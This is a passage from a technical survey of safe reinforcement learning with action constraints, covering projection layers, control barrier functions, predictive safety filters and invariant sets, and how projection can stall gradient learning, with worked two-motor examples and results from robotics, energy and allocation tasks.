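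CC failed for a reason specific to on-policy algorithms such as TRPO, whose update relies on the probability with which the policy drew the action. Pham and colleagues believe that the corrected actions were at first too far from the raw ones to represent the policy. For example, if the policy draws knee torques around 0.9 and the update records 0.6 each time, a step that went better than expected pulls the mean down towards 0.6, and one that went worse pushes it further up. But the motor did the same thing in both cases, so the difference had nothing to do with the choice of torque. TD3 and SAC are off-policy, so they can store executed actions without this problem.

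CPC was the fastest variant, but the comparison does not show why. CPC differs from CP in both its penalty for violations and its second update with corrected actions, and it also updates the network twice on the same data. No variant used the penalty alone.

Pham and colleagues then tested the policies on the real arm. The policy trained without constraints reached its target but knocked over a balloon in the way. The CPC policy went around the balloon, and it also followed a target that a toy train carried past the obstacle, which it had not been trained to do. They also trained a simplified task from scratch on the robot itself, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake in six hours. They warn that these results depend on correct limits and on cameras that locate the obstacle accurately.

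Kasaura and colleagues list OptLayer among the methods whose actor gradient passes through the projection, but these experiments did not train it that way. The layer permits such end-to-end training, which Pham and colleagues left to future work, and all four variants use ordinary TRPO updates on recorded actions. *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes to them the finding that the layer's gradient alone does not lead to efficient learning, but the variant that failed, CC, involves no gradient through the layer.

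Using an optimisation problem as the last layer of a policy became a common approach to action constraints. *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* already contains a faster, approximate version of this layer for dividing up limited resources, and the gradient does flow through it. The paper also moves the penalty from the reward into the actor's loss, so the actor gets a gradient from it immediately instead of only after the critic has learned to predict it.

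## 2019 to 2025: When a limit on actions keeps the system's state safe

Projection guarantees only that the executed action lies in the feasible set. This is enough for a torque limit, because the limit defines the set. A cap of 0.6 on the knee's torque holds at every step, however the knee then moves. Avoiding a collision is harder, because a collision depends on the system's state, and one action changes the state only a little.

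A cart rolls towards a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared and chooses a new action every tenth of a second. Its feasible set contains every action that keeps it off the wall for the next tenth of a second. Two metres from the wall, the set still contains every available action, including full acceleration. Within two steps the set is empty and the cart crashes, even though every earlier action was feasible.

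The feasible set must therefore account for later states. Markgraf and colleagues define it as the actions after which some policy can still satisfy the constraints at all later times. For the cart, the stopping distance after the action, $v^2/10$ at the new speed $v$, must not exceed the remaining distance to the wall. The cart may accelerate fully at 15 metres from the wall but not at 12, because it would then need 11.03 metres to stop and have only 10.98.

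The states from which the cart can still stop form a control invariant set: from each of them, at least one action keeps the system inside the set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write $\Omega^*$ for the largest such set and derive the feasible actions from it:

$$C(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

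Designers rarely know $\Omega^*$ exactly and work with a smaller set or an approximation. (Dalal and colleagues' learned model looks only one step ahead, so they relied on a fixed margin near each boundary.)

### Control barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ assigns each state a safety margin, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require of every action that

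$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

The margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\eta$ per step. After $t$ steps it is still at least $(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, which is never negative if the system starts inside the set. With $\eta=0$ the margin cannot shrink at all, and with $\eta=1$ the next state only has to be in the set.

For example, a robot might set its speed towards a wall every tenth of a second. If $h$ is its distance from the wall in metres and $\eta=0.1$, the inequality caps its speed at 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away. Pham and colleagues' collision limit for the robot arm has the same form.

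A function is a barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the inequality. Distance alone does not qualify for the braking cart, because the brakes hardly change the distance within one step. The cart's margin must also include speed, for example as distance minus $v^2/10$. Cheng and colleagues assume the designer already has a valid function and acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

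The method needs a model in which the action enters linearly, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)a_t + d(s_t)$. The designer supplies $f$ and $g$, which may be crude. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, learns the unknown remainder $d$ from data. For a linear barrier function $h(s)=p^\top s+q$, the filter then computes the smallest correction $\Delta$ to the raw action $u$:

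$$\min_{\Delta,\,\varepsilon}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2 + K\varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top\big(f + g\,(u+\Delta) + \mu\big) - k\,|p|^\top\sigma + q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \varepsilon$$

Actuator limits are further constraints. The term with $\sigma$ is a buffer against model error, and $k=2$ corresponds to 95% confidence. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and depends on the accuracy of the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates.

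The slack $\varepsilon$ is zero as long as a safe action exists. If none does, for instance because the motor is too weak, the very large weight $K$ makes the filter choose the action that violates the inequality least. Cheng and colleagues prove that the state stays in the larger set $h \ge -\varepsilon^{\max}/\eta$ if the slack never exceeds $\varepsilon^{\max}$ there. With $\eta=0.1$, a slack of 0.01 lets $h$ fall to $-0.1$, which may already be a collision.

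They tested the filter with TRPO and DDPG on a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum stayed within the safe range throughout training with both filtered algorithms, but left it by a wide margin with both unfiltered ones. In a second simulation, the controller drove the fourth of five cars and had to keep it at least 2 metres from the neighbouring cars. DDPG failed to learn a good policy with or without the filter, but with the filter the car always kept the required distance.

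Cheng and colleagues also argue that if the raw policy steers at an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the corrected behaviour. They therefore trained an extra network to reproduce the sum of past corrections and added its output to the policy's. The filter checks the combined action, so errors in this network cannot weaken the safety guarantee. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer needed to correct the actions. The experiments compare this design only with unfiltered algorithms, so they don't show how much the extra network contributed.

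### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter avoids the search for a barrier function by planning at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, look for a sequence of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the raw action and ends in a small set of states $\mathcal S_T$ that the designer knows to be safe:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0-u\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i\in\mathcal X,\quad a_i\in\mathcal U,\quad s_N\in\mathcal S_T$$

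Here $s_0$ is the current state, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the sets of permitted states and actions. The system executes only $a_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step. For the cart, $\mathcal S_T$ could be the set of states in which it is at rest. If the horizon $N$ is too short for the cart to stop, the filter rejects actions that are in fact safe.

The filter may fail to find a new full-length plan. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan is still valid, so the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. It can repeat this until the system reaches $\mathcal S_T$, where a simple known controller takes over.

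When the model is inexact, the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits on planned states and actions, and more so for later steps. They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate a small enough model error. The system then stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that a first plan exists, the error bound holds at every step with that probability, and feedback can pull the system back towards its plan at a known rate.

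In Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, a pendulum had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and required each plan to end near the hanging position at low speed. By the last planned step, it had tightened the limits by about 38%. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of data, the pendulum reached the upright position without a violation, while the same learning policy without the filter broke the limits. However, they chose the amount of tightening by simulating samples from their model, so the protection in this example depends on those samples as well as on the theorem.

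*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) addresses the case in which the model is less accurate than assumed. Even small deviations from the model's predictions can leave the safety filter without a solution. The paper adds a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. The system may be outside its limits during the recovery.

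### Robust control invariant sets

The third approach computes an invariant set before training. A set $\Omega$ is robustly control invariant if

$$\text{for every } s\in\Omega \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } F(s,a,w)\in\Omega \text{ for all } w\in W$$

where $F$ is the model and $W$ contains every disturbance that can occur, such as all gusts up to a certain strength. The action has to work for the worst disturbance in $W$, and the designer needs no probabilities.

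Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set by linear inequalities $Hs\le q$. For each action they compute all states that the system could reach in the next step, as a region with centre $c(a)$ and a spread given by a matrix $G$. The action is safe if

$$H\,c(a) + |HG|\,\mathbf 1 \le q$$

The second term is the furthest the spread can push the system towards each boundary. In a linearised model, $c(a)$ is linear in the action, so projection is again a quadratic program.

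As long as the model covers the real system, a system that starts in $\Omega$ always has a feasible action. If a gust exceeds $W$, the next state may lie outside $\Omega$, where the guarantee no longer applies and the feasible set may be empty. Engineers can check the model against recordings of the real system, but only for behaviour they have recorded. Krasowski and colleagues found that, even with a correct model, small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution. They recommend keeping a failsafe controller or the previous solution as a backup.

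The other obstacle is computation. Krasowski and colleagues consider Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a classical way to compute such sets, infeasible for more than four state variables. Training a neural network to approximate the set works for larger systems, but the result is no longer proven safe. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) learns the largest robust invariant set by letting an adversary choose the worst disturbances. It then trains the policy to respect this set with a Lagrangian method, and reports no violations on classic control tasks. This result is experimental and does not guarantee that the trained policies will satisfy the limit at each step.

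### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways for a safeguard to turn an unsafe proposal into a safe action, using the same invariant set for each. Replacement discards the unsafe action and executes either a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking rescales the whole action range to the safe range, so if torques from −1 to 1 are possible and −0.6 to 0.6 are safe, a raw torque of 0.5 becomes 0.3. Their version of masking requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range.

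They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO with ten random seeds each. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated drone, which moves in a vertical plane, in place against random disturbances. They also varied whether the agents learned from the raw action, the raw action with a reward penalty for each correction, the executed action, or both of the last two. For TD3 and SAC, learning from raw actions puts the constraint in the environment, while learning from executed actions comes close to the mixed placement.

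On the pendulum, nearly all combinations of TD3 or SAC with a safeguard ended up performing equally well, but on the drone their performance differed. The table shows average results over 30 test episodes after training, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Safeguard | Learning from | TD3 reward | TD3 actions corrected | SAC reward | SAC actions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | raw action | −0.90 | – | −0.88 | – |
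| Projection | raw action | −0.25 | 26% | −0.20 | 52% |
| Projection | raw action, with penalty | −0.22 | 26% | −0.19 | 49% |
| Projection | executed action | −0.21 | 28% | −0.19 | 49% |
| Random safe action | raw action | −0.19 | 12% | −0.15 | 5% |
| Random safe action | raw action, with penalty | −0.21 | 13% | −0.15 | 5% |
| Random safe action | executed action | −0.18 | 7% | −0.15 | 5% |
| Failsafe controller | raw action | −0.26 | 5% | −0.21 | 17% |
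| Failsafe controller | raw action, with penalty | −0.20 | 5% | −0.17 | 4% |

No safeguarded run violated a limit, whereas unprotected TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 0.95 and 0.96. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one worked better than projecting it to the closest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any remain. Random replacement also lets the algorithm try actions from the whole safe set.

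Averaged over all five configurations, replacement performed best, and both replacement and projection did best with the reward penalty. For TD3 and SAC alone, the penalty clearly helped only with the failsafe controller. With TD3, the three projection variants differed by no more than the spread between episodes, and masking got the best result of all, −0.16. Learning from executed actions made replacement worse on average, but the harm was greatest with PPO, which is on-policy.

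Both tasks are small stabilisation problems, and Krasowski and colleagues call for harder ones. The comparison still shows that equally safe corrections can lead to different performance.

### Penalties and Lagrangian methods

Penalties and Lagrangian methods are attractive mainly because they need no model of the system. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight of a penalty until the expected violation is no higher than a set threshold. With either approach, the controller has to violate the limit to learn about it.

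Setting the budget to zero does not turn this into a hard constraint. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that with a budget near zero, the policy often either stops improving or exceeds the budget anyway. They propose a stricter condition that keeps the discounted sum of future violations below 0.1 in every state. But this sum is also an expectation, so a policy with a 10% chance of crashing now and no risk later meets the limit exactly.

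Zhang and colleagues are equally critical of projection because, in their view, it guarantees a feasible action but not the best feasible one, so the controller sometimes earns less reward.

### Does a filter cost performance?

The criticism is correct for a policy that learned without the filter. If a car's policy steers at an obstacle, the closest safe action may be to brake, when driving around the obstacle would earn more. Oh and colleagues prove that this loss can disappear if the filter is active during training. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter $\phi$, which satisfies two conditions for every state in $\Omega^*$:

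$$\phi(s,a)\in C(s)\ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in C(s)$$

In words, the filter always returns a safe action and never alters one that is already safe. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the reward and the filter do not change over time. It has three parts:

1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm produces.
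2. An algorithm that converges on every ordinary problem of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered system is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible there, then the policy with the same filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The third part holds because any policy combined with the filter is safe, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so that return is still achievable. Projection and replacement both meet the two conditions if they use the full set $C(s)$, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Masking by rescaling does not meet them because it also alters safe actions.

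Under the theorem, a filter can still reduce performance in two ways. First, real filters usually keep the system in a smaller set than $\Omega^*$, and the best policy within that set may be worse. If the cart's filter is designed for brakes half as strong as the real ones, the cart has to slow down earlier than necessary. Second, the theorem applies only to the limit of successful training. It does not establish how quickly TD3 or SAC reaches that limit, or whether it does at all, so Krasowski and colleagues' drone results are compatible with the theorem.

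Oh and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe stop. Over five seeds per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The network-based filter had some, though fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO, which uses a cost budget.

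Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the final return of unfiltered SAC, and on the circle the simulating filter did clearly better. Part of this advantage may exist because the baseline's episodes ended at the first violation. The result of zero violations also depends on the filter's simulation matching the car's motion, which is easier to ensure in a simulator than on a road.

### The guarantee depends on keeping the filter

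The proof of safety holds for any raw action, so the guarantee is the same in all three placements as long as the same filter corrects that action before execution. The placements differ only in how the agent learns. Markgraf and colleagues establish conditions under which the best achievable return is the same whether the constraint is in the environment or in the policy.

The guarantee also requires a perfect filter. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, uses a result similar to Oh and colleagues' theorem but notes that a learned filter is only an approximation, so the result gives no guarantee for the deployed controller.

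Removing the filter after training removes the guarantee. If the environment applies the constraint without a penalty, training gives the policy no incentive to propose safe actions, because the filter corrects the unsafe ones. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone test, SAC with projection still needed corrections on 52% of its steps, so about half of its actions would have been different without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because its robot policies learn to work with that filter.

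Good test results cannot replace the filter. One of the unfiltered controllers that Krasowski and colleagues tested, a version of PPO with a fixed list of actions, had no violations in 30 drone test episodes. But nothing would stop it from choosing an unsafe action in a state those episodes never reached.

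## 2019 to 2021: How projection removes the learning signal

Torque limits and safety filters can both be written as projections onto a feasible set. If the projection is the actor's last layer, the actor's gradient includes the projection's derivative as a factor. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups found that this factor removes part of the critic's gradient, which can leave the actor stuck at an action that is clearly worse than others nearby.

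### The derivative of a projection

Suppose the raw action $u$ violates a single linear limit $n^\top a \le b$, where the vector $n$ has length 1 and points out of the feasible set. The violation is $n^\top u - b$, and the projection removes it by moving straight back along $n$:

$$a = u - (n^\top u - b)\,n \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = I - n n^\top$$

Multiplying a slope $g$ by this matrix gives $g - (n^\top g)\,n$. This removes the component of $g$ along $n$ and leaves the component parallel to the boundary unchanged.

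For example, take two motors with the limit $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and each command between −2 and 2. The task lasts one step, so the Q-function is just the reward:

$$r(a) = -(a_1-0.3)^2 - (a_2-0.3)^2$$

The best action is (0.3, 0.3), well inside the feasible set. The actor proposes (1.2, 0.6), which exceeds the limit by 0.8. The projection takes 0.4 off each command, so the motors execute (0.8, 0.2) and earn −0.26. The slope of the reward at the executed action is (−1.0, 0.2). With $n = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the actor receives

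$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1.0 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The missing part is (−0.4, −0.4), which would have lowered both commands and brought the raw action back towards the feasible set. The remaining part lowers the first command and raises the second by the same amount, so their sum stays at 1.8. After enough updates, the raw action is (0.9, 0.9) and the executed action is (0.5, 0.5), with a reward of −0.08. The slope there, (−0.4, −0.4), is parallel to $n$, so the product is zero. Learning stops in this state, although (0.3, 0.3) would earn a reward of 0.

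The zero derivative is correct. Projection maps the raw actions (0.8, 0.8), (0.9, 0.9) and (1.5, 1.5) to the same executed action, (0.5, 0.5), so the return is flat in that direction. A gradient only measures the effect of small changes, and no small change to (0.9, 0.9) moves it into the feasible set, where the reward starts to rise. With a neural network policy, updates for other states also shift the raw action in this state and may by chance push it back into the feasible set.

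Projection removes more of the gradient at corners. An actor without a squashing layer could propose (3, −0.5), for which the closest feasible action is the corner (2, −1). The limits on the first command and on the sum are both active there, and together they block every direction. The slope of the reward at the corner is (−3.4, 2.6), about four times as steep as at (0.8, 0.2), but none of it reaches the actor. In general, if $k$ independent limits are active on $m$ actuators, the gradient keeps only $m-k$ dimensions. With a single actuator, such as the knee motor, one active limit removes the whole gradient.

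The general formula comes from Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. They differentiate the optimality conditions of the projection problem and get

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

The columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions parallel to all active limits. The matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the boundary. If the limits are linear, $H$ is the identity and the formula reduces to $NN^\top$, which equals $I - nn^\top$ for one active limit. A curved boundary also shrinks the part of the slope that projection does not remove. If the feasible set is a disc and the raw action is four radii from the centre, projection reduces the slope along the edge to a quarter of its original size.

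Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, named this effect the zero-gradient problem. They say it occurs when a raw action lies outside the feasible set and no small change to the actor's parameters changes the executed action. Taken literally, this description covers the knee and the corner but not the straight edge, where (−0.6, 0.6) still gets through. The example shows that losing just one direction can stall learning. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be most severe early in training, when raw actions are likely to be far from the feasible set.

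The same problem occurs outside reinforcement learning. Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, found it in systems that predict the unknown parameters of a convex optimisation problem and train the predictor on the quality of the resulting decision. They prove that smoothing the feasible set resolves the problem in their setting, and they add a penalty on the projection distance. For the two motors, rounding off the corner at (2, −1) would restore the learning signal in one direction there, but it would not help on the straight edge, where the stall at (0.5, 0.5) occurs.

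### A critic trained on raw actions

When the constraint is in the environment, the actor's gradient contains no derivative of the projection. But the critic now estimates the value of proposals, and the projection shapes that value. For the two motors, an exact critic assigns a raw action beyond the sum limit (and not so lopsided that a second limit becomes active) the value

$$Q(u) = -0.08 - \tfrac12 (u_1-u_2)^2$$

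The value depends on the difference between the commands but not on their sum, so it is the same however far the proposal exceeds the limit. The slope at (1.2, 0.6) is again (−0.6, 0.6), and learning again stalls at the executed action (0.5, 0.5).

Markgraf and colleagues later proved this for any convex feasible set. All raw actions that project to the same boundary point have the same value, so an exact critic has no slope between them. These actions form a line if the boundary is smooth at that point and a cone if the point is a corner.

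The two placements differ once the critic is inexact. A projection layer removes the gradient component along $n$ at every update, whereas a learned critic is flat along $n$ only to the extent that the network fits the true value. In the example, the true value is a bowl inside the feasible set and a straight trough outside it. A network that blends the two smoothly near the boundary may leave a slope that points inwards. Markgraf and colleagues note that an imperfect critic can lessen the problem. But the error can also create a slope that points outwards, so a designer cannot rely on this effect.

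They illustrate both cases with a simulated drone in one fixed state, in which the best action was feasible. They trained a critic on random actions and then improved a single action with 50 gradient steps. With the constraint in the environment, the raw action never entered the feasible set, and its projection would have missed the best action too. With the constraint in the policy, the action did not improve in the direction across the boundary. The example demonstrates the mechanism, but it uses only one state and a separately trained critic, so it gives little evidence of how often whole policies get stuck.

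The mixed placement avoids the flat region, but its critic has no training data for infeasible actions. Suppose the critic has learned the reward of the two motors perfectly for every feasible action. If the network happens to continue the same formula outside the feasible set, the slope at (1.2, 0.6) is (−1.8, −0.6), which points straight at the best action. Now add $3\max(0,\ a_1+a_2-1)$ to this critic. The extra term is zero for feasible actions, so the new critic also fits every data point perfectly, and the training data give no reason to prefer either critic. But the slope at (1.2, 0.6) becomes (1.2, 2.4), which pushes the raw action further outside the feasible set.

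### When the best action lies on the boundary

The stall depends on the best action being inside the feasible set. With a different reward, the best feasible action is on the boundary:

$$r(a) = -(a_1-1)^2 - 9\,(a_2-1)^2$$

Without the limit, the best action would be (1, 1). Its projection is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a reward of −2.5. But (0.1, 0.9) also satisfies the limit and gives a reward of −0.9. The reward penalizes errors in the second command nine times as heavily as errors in the first, while Euclidean projection weights both equally.

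Gros and colleagues use a case like this to argue against projecting a policy that comes from Q-learning, a method without an actor that simply picks the action with the highest Q-value. Even if the Q-function is exact on the feasible set, the projection of its overall maximum is generally not the best feasible action. They recommend maximising over the feasible set directly:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in C(s)} Q(s,a)$$

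The maximum in the critic's training target needs the same restriction. This removes the loss, but the controller must then optimise a learned function at every step, which is harder than a projection if the function is a neural network.

The mixed placement has the same fault, even with a critic that extrapolates perfectly. Its actor moves the raw action to (1, 1) and stays there, so the motors execute (0.5, 0.5). Following the gradient through the projection leads to the correct action here. The slope at (0.5, 0.5) is (1, 9), and the projection passes on only its component along the boundary, (−4, 4). The executed action slides along the boundary and stops at (0.1, 0.9), where the slope is (1.8, 1.8) and that component is zero.

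Gros and colleagues therefore recommend including the derivative. They show that an update generally follows a biased gradient if it uses the critic's slope at the executed action but omits the derivative. In a single state with linear limits, the full slope (−1.0, 0.2) and the reduced one (−0.6, 0.6) change the executed action equally, because the projection removes the difference. In the first example, the biased update even avoids the stall, since the slope (−0.4, −0.4) pulls the raw action back into the set. However, when the best action is on the boundary, the slope (1.8, 1.8) keeps pushing the raw action outwards throughout training. This useless push can also change the actions in other states, because an actor network shares its parameters across states.

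Random policies need a different treatment. After projection, a positive probability falls on the boundary, so the executed action has no ordinary density whose logarithm could enter the gradient. Gros and colleagues prove that the density of the raw action can take its place:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\ A(s,\,P_s(u))\big]$$

The advantage $A$ is the Q-value of the executed action minus the average value of the state. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation, for which the usual formula holds, and then lets the approximation error go to zero. The logarithm must be evaluated at the raw sample. The OptLayer variant that failed to learn evaluated it at the corrected action instead.

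Random sampling can also end the stall if some samples are feasible. If a policy for the two motors is centred on (0.9, 0.9) with a standard deviation of 0.3 per command, about 3% of its samples satisfy the limit and show that lower commands earn more reward. With a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than one in a hundred million samples satisfy it.

Gros and colleagues tested the formula for random policies in one small simulation of a two-dimensional system that had to stay inside a circle despite random disturbances. A predictive filter planned ten steps ahead with a deliberately wrong model. They did not compare the result with an uncorrected gradient, so the case for their corrections rests on the proofs.

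### Penalties in the actor's loss

A correct gradient that carries no information needs a second source of information. The simplest is an actor-loss penalty on the distance between the raw and the executed action:

$$L(\theta) = -Q\big(s, P_s(u)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert u - P_s(u)\rVert^2, \qquad u=\mu_\theta(s)$$

The gradient of the squared distance is $2(u - P_s(u))$, which points along the direction the projection removes. For the raw action (1.2, 0.6) and $\lambda = 1$, this gradient is (0.8, 0.8). Subtracting it from (−0.6, 0.6) gives an update direction of (−1.4, −0.2), which lowers both commands.

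The penalty does not guarantee that the raw action enters the feasible set, because its gradient shrinks with the distance. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes 20% of the remaining violation, so the raw action approaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5) but never crosses it. Markgraf and colleagues saw an action stop on the boundary this way in a test on another task. To cross it, the actor needs a step large enough to overshoot, momentum in the optimiser, or a push from another state's update. Once the raw action is inside, the full slope (−0.4, −0.4) applies and moves it to the best action.

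A penalty proportional to the violation itself avoids this weakness because its slope stays constant up to the boundary. With weight 1 and the same step size, the penalty $\max(0,\ u_1+u_2-1)$ brings the raw action to the boundary in four updates.

*Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar, uses a violation penalty of this second kind. The task is to divide a fixed stock of ambulances or bikes among stations, each with a minimum and a maximum. The shares must add up to 1. Losing the gradient across this equality constraint does no harm, because feasible actions don't differ from one another in that direction. Only the minimum and maximum at each station can cause a stall.

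Their first method combines the mixed placement with the penalty. They concede that computing the critic's slope at infeasible actions is theoretically ad hoc. They got the best results with penalty weights of 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bikes. With weights this large, the penalty probably outweighs the critic's slope whenever the raw action is infeasible, which would limit the effect of a meaningless slope.

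Their second method puts an approximate projection into the policy. It first scales the network's outputs $y_k$ into their individual ranges, then spreads the missing or surplus amount evenly over all $n$ stations:

$$z_k = y_k + \frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\sum_j y_j\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial y_j} = \delta_{kj} - \frac1n$$

Here $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the derivative is again $I - nn^\top$, where $n$ is a unit vector with equal entries. If a station falls below its minimum, the layer fixes it at that minimum and redistributes the rest among the others. Once every minimum is met, the layer handles the maximums the same way. A fixed station has a derivative of zero. If only one station is left free, its derivative is also zero ($1 - 1/1 = 0$), so no learning signal remains.

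Bhatia and his co-authors report that the gradient through this layer was not enough for efficient learning because the actor's early outputs were far from feasible, so they added the violation penalty here too. A third method avoids projection by adapting the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The adapted version also keeps each share from exceeding its maximum, but it works only if no station's maximum is too small compared with the others.

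Each method was trained with five random seeds for 10,000 episodes. The ambulance task had 32 vehicles and 25 stations, and the score was the number of emergencies reached within ten minutes. The bike task had 760 bikes and 95 stations, and the score was minus the number of customers who found no bike.

| Task | Conventional planning | Mixed placement with penalty | Adapted softmax | Approximate projection with penalty |
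|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances, regular demand | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
| Ambulances, sudden surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |
| Bikes | −175 | −80.6 | −59.1 | −69.3 |

The approximate projection did much better than the mixed placement when demand surged, and somewhat better on the bike task. Both used a penalty, so the difference supports sending the gradient through the projection. The table omits the projection without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The exact projection layer was at least ten times slower and could not be fully evaluated.

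### Buildings and solar inverters

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) presents PROF, a method that combines an exact projection layer with the squared-distance penalty. Like a predictive safety filter, PROF works with a plan for several future steps and executes only the first action. It derives the feasible set from a simple linear model of the system.

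They plotted the gradients for an action in a two-dimensional set and found the two cases described above. If the unconstrained optimum lies outside the set, the gradient runs along the boundary to the best feasible action. If it lies inside, the gradient never leads off the boundary, which is why they recommend the penalty. They add that a system whose optimum lies inside the set probably doesn't need a constraint. That is true of a finished policy that already behaves well, but a robot in training proposes infeasible actions long before it finds the optimum.

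In the first experiment, the policy controlled the water temperature of a heating system in a simulated 600-square-metre university space. The room had to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C during working hours. The network first learned to imitate a standard controller and then trained with PPO over three winter months, with a penalty weight of 10. PROF used 4% less heating energy than Gnu-RL, the best earlier learning controller, and about 8% less than a version that applied the same projection but sent no gradient through it. The spread across five runs was about 6% for both versions, so the gradient's benefit is plausible but not certain. On some cold mornings the room was still too cold, because even full heating for the three hours of the plan could not warm it in time.

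The second experiment controlled 21 solar installations on a simulated power grid. The policy had to feed in as much solar power as possible while keeping every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. Over one week, or 604,800 one-second steps, PROF never violated a voltage limit, even though its network started with random weights. A standard control rule violated the limits 22.3% of the time. After one day of training, PROF performed almost identically to the optimum for its linear model. The true optimum wasted less power, but computing it took 1.02 seconds per step, longer than the step itself. PROF took 4.5 milliseconds per step for the network and 8.6 for the projection.

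In both applications, the objective pushes the action against a limit. Heating costs least when it is off, as Chen and colleagues note, and a solar panel earns most when it feeds in all the power it can. The experiments therefore mostly cover the case in which the gradient through a projection already leads to the right action. They show that the layer works well in that case, but they hardly test whether the penalty fixes stalled learning.

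### Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

Lin and colleagues removed the projection's derivative from the actor's update. For each state in the batch, their algorithm, Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO), uses the critic to find a better feasible action and then trains the actor to imitate that action.

1. It projects the raw action to get $a = P_s(u)$ and computes the critic's slope $g$ at $a$.
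2. It finds the feasible action that lies furthest in the direction of the slope, $c = \arg\max_{c' \in C(s)} g^\top c'$.
3. It moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way there, to the reference action $\tilde a = a + \alpha\,(c - a)$.
4. It takes one gradient step on the squared distance $\lVert u - \tilde a\rVert^2$, treating $\tilde a$ as a constant.

The second and third steps are the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956. The reference action is always feasible because it lies on the line segment between two points of a convex set. The method uses the critic's slopes only at feasible actions, where the critic has data.

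For the two motors, the slope at the executed action (0.8, 0.2) is (−1.0, 0.2), and the feasible action furthest in that direction is (−2, 2). With $\alpha = 0.05$, the reference action is

$$\tilde a = (0.8,\ 0.2) + 0.05\,\big((-2,\ 2)-(0.8,\ 0.2)\big) = (0.66,\ 0.29)$$

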